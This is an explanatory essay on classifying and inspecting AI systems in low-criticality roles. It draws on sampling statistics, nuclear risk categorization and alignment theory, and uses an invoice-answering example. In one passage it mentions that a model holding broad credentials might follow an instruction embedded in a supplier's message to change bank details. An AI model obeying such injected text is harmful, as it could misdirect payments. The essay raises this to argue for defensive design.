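# Verifying AI systems in low-criticality roles: classification, sampling and periodic inspection

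## Low-criticality roles and the case for lighter verification

Verification of an AI system is the gathering of evidence that its outputs are good enough for the work it does. How much evidence that takes depends on the work. A system that sets drug doses needs a very strong case before anyone switches it on. A system that files a company's old photographs by year does not, and anyone who tested it to the same standard would spend more on the tests than its mistakes could ever cost. Filing photographs is a low-criticality role: a use of an AI system in which no small number of errors can cause serious or irreversible harm. (Theorists of AI alignment study an idealised version of this condition under the name of the low-stakes setting.)

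Whether a role qualifies depends on three properties. Severity is how much harm one error does. Reversibility is whether someone can undo that harm later without undue difficulty. Accumulation is how many errors can build up before anyone finds and fixes the cause. A role has to pass on all three, because errors that are harmless individually can do harm when repeated many times.

Indexing for MEDLINE, the database doctors and researchers use to search the biomedical literature, is close to a textbook case of a low-criticality role. Since April 2022, the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) has used software to assign the subject terms by which searchers find articles in every MEDLINE journal. One wrong term harms nobody directly, users can report it, and a curator can replace it. When NLM introduced a newer indexing program, it kept human curators on roughly one-third of the automatically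 indexed articles, focusing on what users search for most, such as clinical trials and papers on genes. The main weakness is that errors can accumulate. The scoping review *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* lists 2025 work by Amar-Zifkin and colleagues reporting that the software often overlooks important concepts and may weaken literature searches. Thousands of terms missing for the same reason could hide relevant trials from a team compiling a medical review, so the role stays low-criticality only while someone tracks how many errors there are.

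Meeting reminders are a more mundane example. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score about a million tool calls (single actions by an AI agent, such as running code or sending a message) for risk from 1 to 10. Sending reminders to meeting participants averaged 1.7, although the agents did it largely on their own. Only 0.8% of all actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example. An agent can't unsend a reminder with the wrong time either, but it can correct the mistake with a second message, which is the sense of reversibility that matters here. The scores come from the model itself and cover one provider's traffic. They also treat each action in isolation, so they provide evidence about severity and reversibility but hardly any about accumulation.

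Note-taking in social work is a clerical task, but the role is not low-criticality, because other people use the notes to make decisions about someone's care. By the time anyone disputes a sentence in a note, a decision may already rest on it. Developers market AI transcription tools for this work as administrative help, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, which reports on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Drawing on the same study, the charity CARE (2026) says that 85 local authorities use the tools for social care and that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, warns of serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly.

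Criticality should therefore be classified by use, since neither the task nor the model determines it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of a credit-decision pipeline and an internal search assistant that run on the same model. It argues that they should not share a "failure budget", the number of failures per 1,000 requests that the operator will accept. The budget counts a critical failure as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5. This weighting may be sensible for tracking failures within a role whose worst failure is tolerable, but it would be a bad test of whether a role is low-criticality, because six low-severity failures would count as much as one critical failure.

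### Before, during and after use

People can check an AI system at three points. Verification before use covers tests, deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and hard limits on what it can access. Supervision during use means a person approves each action, or watches and steps in in time to prevent harm. Inspection means checking a sample of finished work against a standard. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make the same distinction using the terms ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post. They use "control" only for measures that prevent failures, and classify after-the-event review as "oversight", which finds and repairs failures.

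Verification of an AI system in a low-criticality role relies mainly on inspection. The system still needs some verification before use, enough to show that its error rate starts near the acceptable level and that its permissions keep each error small. It can largely do without live supervision. Manheim and Homewood allow for this where people can fix errors afterwards at an acceptably low cost, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. They say that AI Dungeon, a text game, arguably needs no supervision by its operator at all, but add that developers find it easy to call entertainment harmless without having thought about it.

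Live supervision of trivial work is often less useful than it sounds. A clerk who must approve two hundred near-identical replies a day will soon approve them unread, and Manheim and Homewood list boredom and alert fatigue among the ways in which human control fails. As users of Claude Code, a programming agent, gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. Anthropic found that newcomers let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. In a low-criticality role, people can stop watching too, provided that someone checks the work afterwards.

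Inspection is useless if the inspector cannot recognise an error, and Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs. Inspectors may also detect errors late, or the system's own effects may hide them. Manheim and Homewood give the example of predictive policing, where patrols sent to a district record more crime there, and the records then seem to confirm the prediction.

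### What an error-free sample can prove

Lighter verification would save money in any role, but the better argument for using it in low-criticality roles is that their requirements are relaxed enough for testing to show that a system meets them.

Suppose a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong, and each item is right or wrong independently of the rest. One item comes out right with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean items can then rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms on both sides gives

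n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, dividing −2.996 by −0.01005 gives 298.07, so the tester needs 299 items without an error. The confidence level describes the test procedure, which a system with an error rate of 1% or worse will pass at most one time in twenty.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
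| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3, and −ln(1 − p) is very nearly p when p is small, the formula simplifies to the "rule of three", which says that after n clean items the error rate could still be as high as 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety specialists use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule is crude for small samples. After ten clean runs, the error rate could be as high as 25.9% by the exact formula, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates for AI agents, but the rule of three gives 30%. Other confidence levels use a different number in place of 0.05. For example, 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% takes 459 clean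 items.

Each tenfold tightening of the requirement requires ten times as many items, which makes this approach impractical for safety-critical work. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* gives the most often quoted figure for civil aircraft as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. With hours in place of items, the formula requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

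The classic statement of this problem is a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure. The answer was 1,141,550 years with one unit on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel. They then considered two obvious alternatives. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but on data from six programs, finding just the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second was to run several separately written versions and let them vote, but the gain depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would take as much testing as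 the original problem.

Butler and Finelli concluded that one must either lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up on proving reliability by experiment. Neither option appealed to them, since they were writing about aircraft and reactors. In a low-criticality role, the lower requirement is the correct one because an error does little harm. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest", which is enough for work such as supplier emails.

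Much ordinary AI testing falls between the two extremes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the required evidence on a cost ratio, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay. With a ratio of 100 and even prior odds that the model is unsafe, a clean test needs at least 915 trials if the harm would occur in 1% of them, and 92,097 if it would occur in 0.01%. According to the paper, the smaller number is comfortably within existing practice and the larger one is out of reach. At a ratio of 1, which is the limiting case of a low-criticality role, the paper's rule requires no test evidence.

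Confidence can also come from sources other than tests. Even for avionics, Bishop, a reliability researcher at City University London, argues for counting outside safeguards and the repair of faults once operators detect them, since both reduce the harm that follows from a given failure rate. In a low-criticality role, most of that reduction comes from repair.

A bound on a system's error rate is useful only to people who can tolerate the errors that rate implies. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a system with an error rate of 0.5% that takes 1,000 actions unattended will fail five times on average, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

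The formula also rests on assumptions, and most of the practical work is keeping them true. One assumption is that the tests are independent. If 299 sampled replies all concern the same late payment, they are closer to one test than to 299. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures leads to dangerously optimistic claims. In one worked example from its companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent eventually becomes less confident in the bound as failure-free tests accumulate, because a very long series of them is also what one would see if the tests merely repeated each other.

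The test work must also resemble the real work. Software is either correct or incorrect for a given input, as Butler and Finelli observe, and the apparent randomness of its failures comes from which inputs happen to arrive. (Language models add some randomness of their own.) The error rate p therefore describes a system together with its stream of work, and it can change when the work changes. If a reviewer removes bad outputs before anyone counts them, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, a problem that *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes. Whoever counts must also be able to see the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises its medical readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked when a report gives zero events. The tester should fix the rules beforehand, since choosing a classifier's operating point after seeing the results can make it look better than it is,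 according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024).

### The invoice example

The figures in this example are invented. A firm uses one vendor's language model in its 50 offices to answer suppliers' questions about their invoices, such as when the firm will pay one or why a payment was short. Each office has one deployment, meaning one instance of the system at work in one place. The 50 deployments form a fleet, which is the set of all deployments that rely on the same model, vendor or update channel. The model can read the payment records but cannot release money or change a supplier's bank details, and those permissions would put it in a different role.

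Each of the 50 offices handles 200 items a day, so the fleet handles 10,000. Normally 1% of the answers are wrong, and the firm's tolerated error rate is 2%. A fault raises the rate to 5%. A local fault, such as an outdated price list in one office, raises that office's errors from 2 a day to 10. A shared fault, such as a bad vendor update, raises the whole fleet's errors from 100 a day to 500. An error costs $4, mostly for the time a clerk spends sorting it out when the supplier writes back, and checking an item costs $2. The firm accepts at most 5,000 errors, or $20,000, between corrections.

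Checking every answer would cost $20,000 a day, to prevent errors that normally cost $400 a day, or $2,000 when there is a shared fault. Checking 299 answers costs $598. But requiring an error-free sample would be a mistake. It takes 149 clean items to support the tolerated error rate of 2%, and an office running at its normal 1% would produce 149 clean items only about 22% of the time. The firm would fail nearly four in five offices that were running normally, which is why inspectors in such roles use sampling plans that allow some errors.

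Whoever is responsible for the system first sorts its components by what happens when each one fails, and decides how many errors each role can tolerate before correction. A component is a model together with the data, tools and permissions it has in one function. They then reduce the pre-deployment checks to match. Next, they measure how often different deployments fail together, and adjust the error limits and the handling of updates to allow for shared faults. Finally, they draw and grade a sample, and decide how often to inspect and what to do when the result is bad.

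## Classifying components by what happens when they fail

Nuclear engineers had to solve this sorting problem long before it arose with AI. A reactor as a whole is a high-criticality system, but many of its parts could fail without much consequence. Since 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has let operators of power reactors reduce the verification of equipment that contributes little to safety, provided they first identify that equipment. The rule, section 50.69 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.69), sets out how to do so. Its current text appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*.

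Older US regulations start from a fixed list of accidents that a nuclear plant must withstand. Equipment that the plant needs in one of those accidents counts as "safety-related", and the operator must provide extra qualification tests, records, reports and quality checks for it. NRC's final rule, *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), calls these extras "special treatment". Regulators drew up the list of accidents before they had data from working plants. By 2005 US plants had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years, and risk calculations could draw on that record. Those calculations showed that some safety-related equipment had little bearing on safety and that some equipment that did matter had not been classed as safety-related, according to the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), a guide for operators from the Nuclear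 Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

The rule keeps the old label and adds a second one for whether the equipment performs a safety-significant function. A function is safety-significant if losing or degrading it could significantly increase risk, reduce safety margins or weaken defence in depth (layered protections, so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident). Each label has two values, which gives four risk-informed safety classes (RISCs).

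| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1: all special treatment stays | RISC-2: existing requirements stay, and the operator monitors performance |
| **Low significance** | RISC-3: lighter treatment, with periodic inspection | RISC-4: no new requirements |

RISC-2 and RISC-3 are the reason to have the grid at all, because they hold the equipment that the official label gets wrong.

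### How a nuclear operator classifies equipment

The rule is voluntary. An operator who wants the lighter treatment applies for a licence amendment, and the NRC approves the classification process instead of ruling on each component. In its guidance, the NRC accepts the NEI procedure as one way to comply. The procedure has eight steps: gathering information about the plant, mapping each system's functions, assessing the significance of components, checking defence in depth, provisionally classifying the functions, running a sensitivity study, taking the result to an expert panel, and assigning the final classes. Safety-related equipment starts in RISC-1 and stays there unless there is a case for RISC-3, which the operator must document before dropping any requirement.

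The component assessment uses a probabilistic risk model of the individual plant, which sets out the events that could start an accident, the equipment that would then have to fail, and how likely each failure is. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to reactor core damage gives the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per year. At a minimum, the model must cover severe accidents that begin inside the plant while it is at full power, and outside experts must review it.

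Analysts use the model to calculate two measures of importance for each component. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of total risk that comes from accident sequences in which the component fails. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if the component had failed. A component can score low on one and high on the other. For example, suppose a part fails one time in 2,000, and the plant's core damage frequency is 10 in a million per year but would be 50 in a million with the part broken. The part's Fussell-Vesely importance is only 0.2% because it so rarely fails, and anyone who looked only at past losses would class it as minor. Its risk achievement worth, however, is 5.

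NEI has operators separately assess fires, earthquakes, other external hazards, shutdown periods and ordinary internal faults. In a combined figure, a component that is vital in one kind of emergency would look unimportant if that kind of emergency contributed only 1% of the plant's risk.

Operators must classify whole systems, not just selected parts, because functions belong to systems, and someone who looks at one pump in isolation can easily overlook a function it serves. Every component that supports a significant function starts out classified as significant, and a component with several functions takes the class of the most important one. Engineers can then go back to the panel and argue for a lower class for an individual part if its failure could not stop the function. NEI's examples include a valve locked open and a drain line too small to divert much water.

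The panel needs expertise in risk modelling, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering, and NEI recommends at least five members. The panel can raise a component's class based on operating experience, but it cannot lower the class of a component found significant in the internal-events model or the defence-in-depth check. It may, however, send back an evaluation that it considers badly done. It also decides some doubtful cases, such as a component that looks significant only in a sensitivity study. A majority is enough for a decision, and the record includes any dissent.

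The risk model includes common-cause events, in which a single fault disables several similar components together. The defence-in-depth check also covers common causes. The operator assumes that a candidate for RISC-3 has failed along with every identical low-class backup in its system, then checks whether the plant can still perform the function. Without this check, an operator could class two pumps as minor because each is the other's spare.

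Once a component is in RISC-3, the operator can drop the nuclear quality assurance programme for it, along with formal environmental qualification, some code-mandated tests and certain event reports. The component's job and its design requirements do not change. The operator must still have "reasonable confidence" that it would work in an accident or an earthquake, must inspect and test it periodically, and must correct defects in good time. If a defect is significant, the operator must also find the cause and stop it from recurring. If inspection results show that RISC-3 components fail about as often as the risk evaluation assumed, or more often, the operator must adjust either the class or the treatment.

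A review of the whole classification is due at least once every two refuelling outages, which at American plants means roughly every three to four years. NEI adds that if operators learn that a low-class component can stop a significant function, or has already done so, they should re-evaluate it immediately, without waiting for the scheduled review.

The procedure in 50.69 looks stable. On July 1, 2026, the NRC announced a broad overhaul of reactor licensing (NRC, 2026), but the proposed text, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would change only one cross-reference in 50.69. The proposal would extend the same idea elsewhere through a voluntary quality assurance scheme that grades its requirements by how much each item contributes to safety and risk.

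### Raising every failure rate at once

Importance measures are calculated for one component at a time, so they can miss the effect of slightly neglecting many components at once. Suppose two pumps back each other up and each independently fails one time in 100, so that both fail together one time in 10,000. That rises to 5 in 10,000 if one pump becomes five times less reliable, and to 25 in 10,000 if both do. The last figure is the relevant one because lighter treatment applies to all the low-significance equipment at once.

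The sensitivity study in NEI 00-04 tests this directly. Analysts raise the failure rates of all low-significance components in the risk model at once, including the rates for common-cause failures, and recalculate the risk of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. They do this for each system as the panel considers it, and again for all the systems classified so far. If the increase in risk exceeds the NRC's guidelines, they can tighten the thresholds for significance and move some components back into the high-significance category.

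The guide gives "a factor of 3 to 5" as an example but does not fix a number. An NRC advisory committee had found the case for a factor of five in an earlier draft weak and asked for a stronger justification. The lower end of the range is in current use. *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, applies a factor of 3 to pipes and other pressure-retaining parts.

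NEI's two considerations for choosing the factor are more useful than the number itself. The plant must be able to bear the added risk if every rate rises by that factor, and the monitoring programme must be able to detect a rise of that size. A system must therefore be able to tolerate any deterioration its inspectors could miss.

The same reasoning applies to the invoice example, whose figures are invented. A sample of 299 answers normally contains about 3 wrong ones. If the error rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, the sample would contain 4 or 5, which nobody could distinguish from chance. At 5% it would contain about 15, which is hard to miss, so a fivefold increase is a reasonable one for this firm to test for. It also matches the shared fault in the example. The firm can tolerate that fault for some days but not for months, so the work can stay in the low class only if someone inspects it.

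The guide's assumption that components rarely get worse together does not carry over to AI components that share a language model. NEI regards the sensitivity study as deliberately pessimistic because it considers such a decline across a large group "exceedingly unlikely". Plant operators normally leave common-cause failures between different systems out of the risk model, on the grounds that different designs and working conditions make them negligible. Engineers have reason to believe this of pumps and valves from different makers, but components that run on one language model lack that diversity. A bad vendor update could make sorting and drafting worse in all 50 offices on the same morning, so the operator of an AI fleet should treat a simultaneous rise in failures as an ordinary kind of fault.

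### The same steps for AI components

Few organisations have a risk model of their AI systems, and few need one for work of this kind. The rest of the procedure translates fairly directly:

1. Draw the boundary around the whole job, from the incoming message to the last thing anyone does with the output, and list the functions that must not fail.
2. For each component, list what it can read, change, send and spend, and find out who or what acts on its output. The credentials are better evidence than the design document.
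3. Assume that the component fails on every item, and then that it fails once in the worst way its permissions allow. Write down what happens, whether anyone can reverse it, and who would notice.
4. Repeat the exercise without any backup that uses the same model, including an AI reviewer from the same vendor.
5. Raise the error rates of all the low-class components together, by a factor that inspection could detect, and see whether the organisation could bear the result.
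6. Give the classification to a few people who know the work from different sides, such as a clerk who does it, an engineer who runs the system and someone who deals with the complaints. Let them raise a class but not lower it.
7. Record the class with its conditions, and set a date for review.

The record should describe the arrangement that someone examined, because the class holds only for that arrangement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists what a verification finding should specify, and most of the list applies equally well here: the version and its integrations, the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, the division of authority between person and machine, the data and outside tools that influence the result, and whatever the reviewers left out. The paper is about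 formal outside assessments, but a firm with a minor clerical system could fit the same information on one page.

The firm in the invoice example might classify three components. One sorts incoming queries by subject and sends them to the right queue. Another writes replies that go out without a clerk reading them. The third, which a manager has suggested adding, would change a supplier's bank details on request. All three would use the same vendor's model.

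| Component | Worst single error | Can anyone undo it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting queries | A warning about fraud ends up in a routine queue | Only if someone sees the warning in time | Low, if such warnings have another route |
| Drafting replies | A supplier receives a wrong payment date, or another supplier's prices | The date, with a second message; the prices, no | Low, if the model can read only the records of the supplier who wrote |
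| Changing bank details | The firm pays a thief | Often not | Not low |

Sorting errors can be serious, although sorting looks like the most harmless of the three and a clerk can fix nearly all its errors in a minute or two by forwarding a message. Some suppliers write to report that a stranger has been using their name to ask for payments. If those messages can reach the people who can freeze an account only through the sorter, it supports a function that must not fail. NEI has its panels look for this by checking whether emergency procedures depend on the component as the sole means of doing something. The firm can either put the sorter in a higher class or, more cheaply, give suppliers a telephone number for reporting fraud.

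Most of the errors in the invoice example arise in drafting replies. The classification of this component depends on which payment records the model can read. A model that can read every supplier's records could quote one company's prices to a competitor, and that disclosure can't be undone. If the software shows the model only the records of the supplier who wrote, the worst ordinary error is a wrong statement that a second message can correct.

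Changing bank details fails the severity and reversibility criteria, whatever the error rate. One payment of more than $20,000 to a wrong account would exceed the loss that the firm accepts between corrections. The firm could instead have the model prepare a change request and a clerk phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before entering the new account. Preparing the request might then qualify as low-criticality, because the phone call would stop a bad request. It would not qualify if the clerk just clicked "approve". NEI warns panels against relying too much on operators' actions to make up for weaknesses in the design, and that warning should apply here because clerks tend to approve routine items unread.

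### Legal categories

Legislators also sort AI systems, mainly by field of use. Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes these as domains where failures may harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems must demonstrate compliance, some through internal checks and others through an outside assessor.

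Article 6(3) contains the exemptions that come closest to the idea of a low-criticality role. In the Act as adopted in 2024, a system with a listed purpose escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
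- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decision, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider judges whether a system is high-risk and has to document that judgement before putting the system on the market.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, sets the test that US federal agencies must use to classify their AI. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and an agency that disagrees about a particular use must say so in writing. A use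 can still be high-impact when a person is involved in the decision.

Both tests mainly concern influence on decisions that affect people. They suit that purpose but are less useful for deciding how closely to check an office system. None of the three invoice components has a purpose listed in Annex III, so EU law puts a system that can redirect a supplier's payments in the same category as one that sorts the mail. The exemptions can also encourage people to judge a task by its description. The Act's preamble gives classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. It usually is one, but in a benefits office those documents include appeals with a deadline, which a misfiled appeal could miss.

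Nobody should therefore treat a system's role as low-criticality if the law classes the system as high-risk or high-impact, but the operator of any other system still has to work out what happens when it fails. The criteria that Kalkar and colleagues suggest to lawmakers are closer to what an operator needs, because they include the severity and reversibility of harm, the system's autonomy, and whether people can contest its decisions.

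### Choosing between a list and a calculation

The nuclear industry has argued for years about whether to classify equipment by a fixed list or by calculated risk, and the arguments apply to AI with little change.

The argument for calculation is that it can distinguish between components that a list treats alike. For hazards without a full risk model, NEI has operators use a screening method that counts everything the plant relies on for protection as significant. A barrier against tornado debris is then significant even at a site that rarely has tornadoes, though a calculation might show that it hardly matters. Such a coarse method can defeat the purpose of classification. NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025) notes that trials of one early method for pipes and other pressure-retaining parts put almost all of them in the high class. An office that labels every AI component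 "critical" has the same problem, and its staff will soon ignore the label.

The first argument for using a list is that risk figures can become wrong once they are acted on. A risk figure multiplies how often a component fails by how bad the failure is, and a component with a low figure gets lighter treatment, which can change how often it fails. The methods the NRC had previously accepted for pipes avoid this circularity by assuming the pipe has already broken. They classify it only by the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that core damage would follow the break. The NRC accepts that this is conservative, but the class stays valid when the treatment changes.

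To bring frequency back into the classification, EPRI submitted a method in 2023 that compared each pipe's contribution to yearly risk with a threshold. NRC staff objected that a pipe with a rupture frequency of 1 in 100 million per year could be classed as low even if a rupture was certain to cause core damage. Repair crews could then use lower-quality materials whose failure probability was unknown. EPRI replied that a severe consequence is not the same as a high risk, and that ignoring frequency leads to over-cautious treatment of pipes that hardly affect total risk. As a compromise, it added a limit based on consequence alone. A pipe is now significant if the chance of core damage after a break exceeds 1 in 100, however rarely it breaks. The older methods set this limit at 1 in 10,000.

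The revised method, which the NRC approved in July 2025, has twelve criteria for putting a part in the high class. Ten are generic configurations and lists of equipment, one uses figures from the plant's own risk model, and one deals with supports.

A mixture of list and calculation is also best for AI components, with the list used for most decisions. Error rates for language models depend on the incoming work and can change with a vendor's next update, so a low rate measured in March is poor grounds for giving a component access to bank details in June. Severity and reversibility should therefore be handled by a list of actions that applies whatever the error rate: moving money, deleting the only copy of a record, disclosing confidential data, making commitments that bind the firm, and anything that affects someone's health or legal position. A component that can do any of these is outside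 the low class until someone removes that power or puts an independent check in front of it. Accumulation should be calculated, because it depends on quantities a firm can count, such as volumes and costs.

Other industries make the same choice. Banks rate the "materiality" of a model, and aviation authorities assign software to levels according to the effect of its failure.

### How classification goes wrong

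The most common mistake is probably to classify a component by its job title. The "supplier correspondence assistant" in the invoice example is low-criticality, but an engineer in a hurry may connect it to the accounts system with a general-purpose credential that can also edit supplier records. The role would then no longer be low-criticality, even though the title, task and model were unchanged. A clerk with more access than the job requires would usually leave it unused, but a language model reads messages from strangers all day and might follow an instruction in one of them to update a supplier's bank account. The remedy is to test what the credential can do, classify the assistant accordingly, and withdraw any access the task does not need.

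A correct classification can also become wrong later, when people find new uses for a component that works well. In the invoice example, one office might start to accept the model's replies as evidence in disputes over late payment. Another might ask it which suppliers seem unreliable and stop ordering from them. Although the software hasn't changed, a wrong answer could now lead to a lawsuit or a lost contract instead of wasting a few minutes of a clerk's time, so the firm's $4 estimate of its cost is too low. Because the new users are often in a different department, the system's owners may learn of these uses late.

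Kalkar and colleagues would not let a finding carry over automatically to a new workflow, customer base, jurisdiction or consequential use, and would have evaluators reassess a system whenever the developer updates the underlying model. That is reasonable for a high-risk system. In a low-criticality role, full reassessment after every update would cost more than it saved, and a quick check that the recorded conditions still hold should usually be enough. New permissions, new data sources and new uses of the output deserve a proper reclassification, because any of them can change the worst consequence of an error. A review every few years suits valves but is much too slow for software that an office can put to a new use in an afternoon. When new information moves a component from RISC-3 to RISC-1, NEI's guide requires the operator to restore the level of assurance that the higher class demands.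 Similarly, an AI component that moves to a more critical role needs the tests that were skipped originally.

The hardest mistake to spot is classifying a component as minor when its failure can stop the system around it. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made a large part of the web unreachable. The component behind it was a bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program. A wrong score normally means that a site blocks a genuine visitor or lets a bot through, so the model looks fairly minor if judged only by its scoring errors.

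Cloudflare's report on the outage traces the failure to the model's configuration file, which lists the traits, or "features", that the model uses. The company regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to machines throughout its network. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. The software that routes traffic had a fixed limit of 200 features, far above the roughly 60 in normal use, and it crashed when it loaded the oversized file. Sites began to return errors at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after they had replaced the file with an earlier version, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

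Cloudflare was running two generations of its routing software during the incident. The newer version crashed on the bad file. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away many genuine visitors, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing. The same fault in the same component caused either an outage or a nuisance, depending on how the routing software handled the failure.

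An error rate would not have revealed this, because it could happen without the model scoring any request wrongly. Classifying a component therefore requires considering silence, delay and malformed output as well as wrong answers. For the invoice sorter, that means checking what the mail system does when the sorter returns nothing or a category that does not exist. If the message goes to a clerk, the sorter can keep its low class. If the whole queue stops, a sorter failure can disrupt the firm's correspondence as much as a mail server failure. The firm can find out in a few minutes by switching the sorter off at a quiet time and sending it some messages.

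## Setting how much error a role can absorb before correction

An AI component that meets the criteria for severity and reversibility can still do harm if its errors pile up. The people responsible for it must therefore decide how many errors they will accept before someone corrects the fault. In the invoice example, which uses invented figures, the limit is 5,000 errors. Research on AI alignment offers a theory of such limits, which grew out of the harder problem of using a system safely when nobody can predict its individual mistakes.

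### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a situation as low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. People then need to care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the incoming work changes, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers train it on the new cases and it adapts before much harm builds up. They therefore don't have to anticipate every awkward case before deployment.

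The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the final outcome, assuming that the system behaves well from then on.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The benchmark is an aligned model, meaning one of similar ability that does what its developers want. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts Christiano's goal of keeping the total loss compared with that benchmark within O(ρk√T), where O means "up to a constant factor". The total loss may grow in proportion to the worst single error and to the delay, but only with the square root of the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions raise the limit on total loss tenfold, so the limit on average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

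As a rough estimate, if ρ is the $4 cost of an invoice error, the system learns after every decision, and the constant is 1, the loss is at most $400 over the first 10,000 decisions, or 4 cents per decision. Over the first million, it is at most $4,000, or 0.4 cents per decision.

The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn from a stream of cases while in use. Christiano values each decision on the assumption that all later ones are good, so the losses from each decision add up to the total without double counting. Theorists call this sum "regret". They have proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, keeps regret to the order of √T if the loss is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point.

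The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano expects a similar result for them on heuristic grounds. If training cannot find the best possible model, the aligned benchmark is limited in the same way, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This reasoning works only if an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. It argues that a policy from early in training can be a different algorithm from the final one, and that training can settle on a policy that is simpler than the intended one and wrong. In its experiment, stopping early would have produced an agent that did not seek the cheese it was supposed to find. The experiment is a toy problem, and the general argument relies on an analogy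 between training and Bayesian inference, so the paper shows how the heuristic can fail but not how often it does.

Theorists have also proved stronger bounds for idealised versions of training on human preferences. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with proving that regret grows only as log T, and proves that regret under another measure stays below a constant however long training continues. This second measure scores the answer the system ranks highest. The people giving feedback see randomly sampled answers, so the measure leaves out some of the poor answers they see while the system learns.

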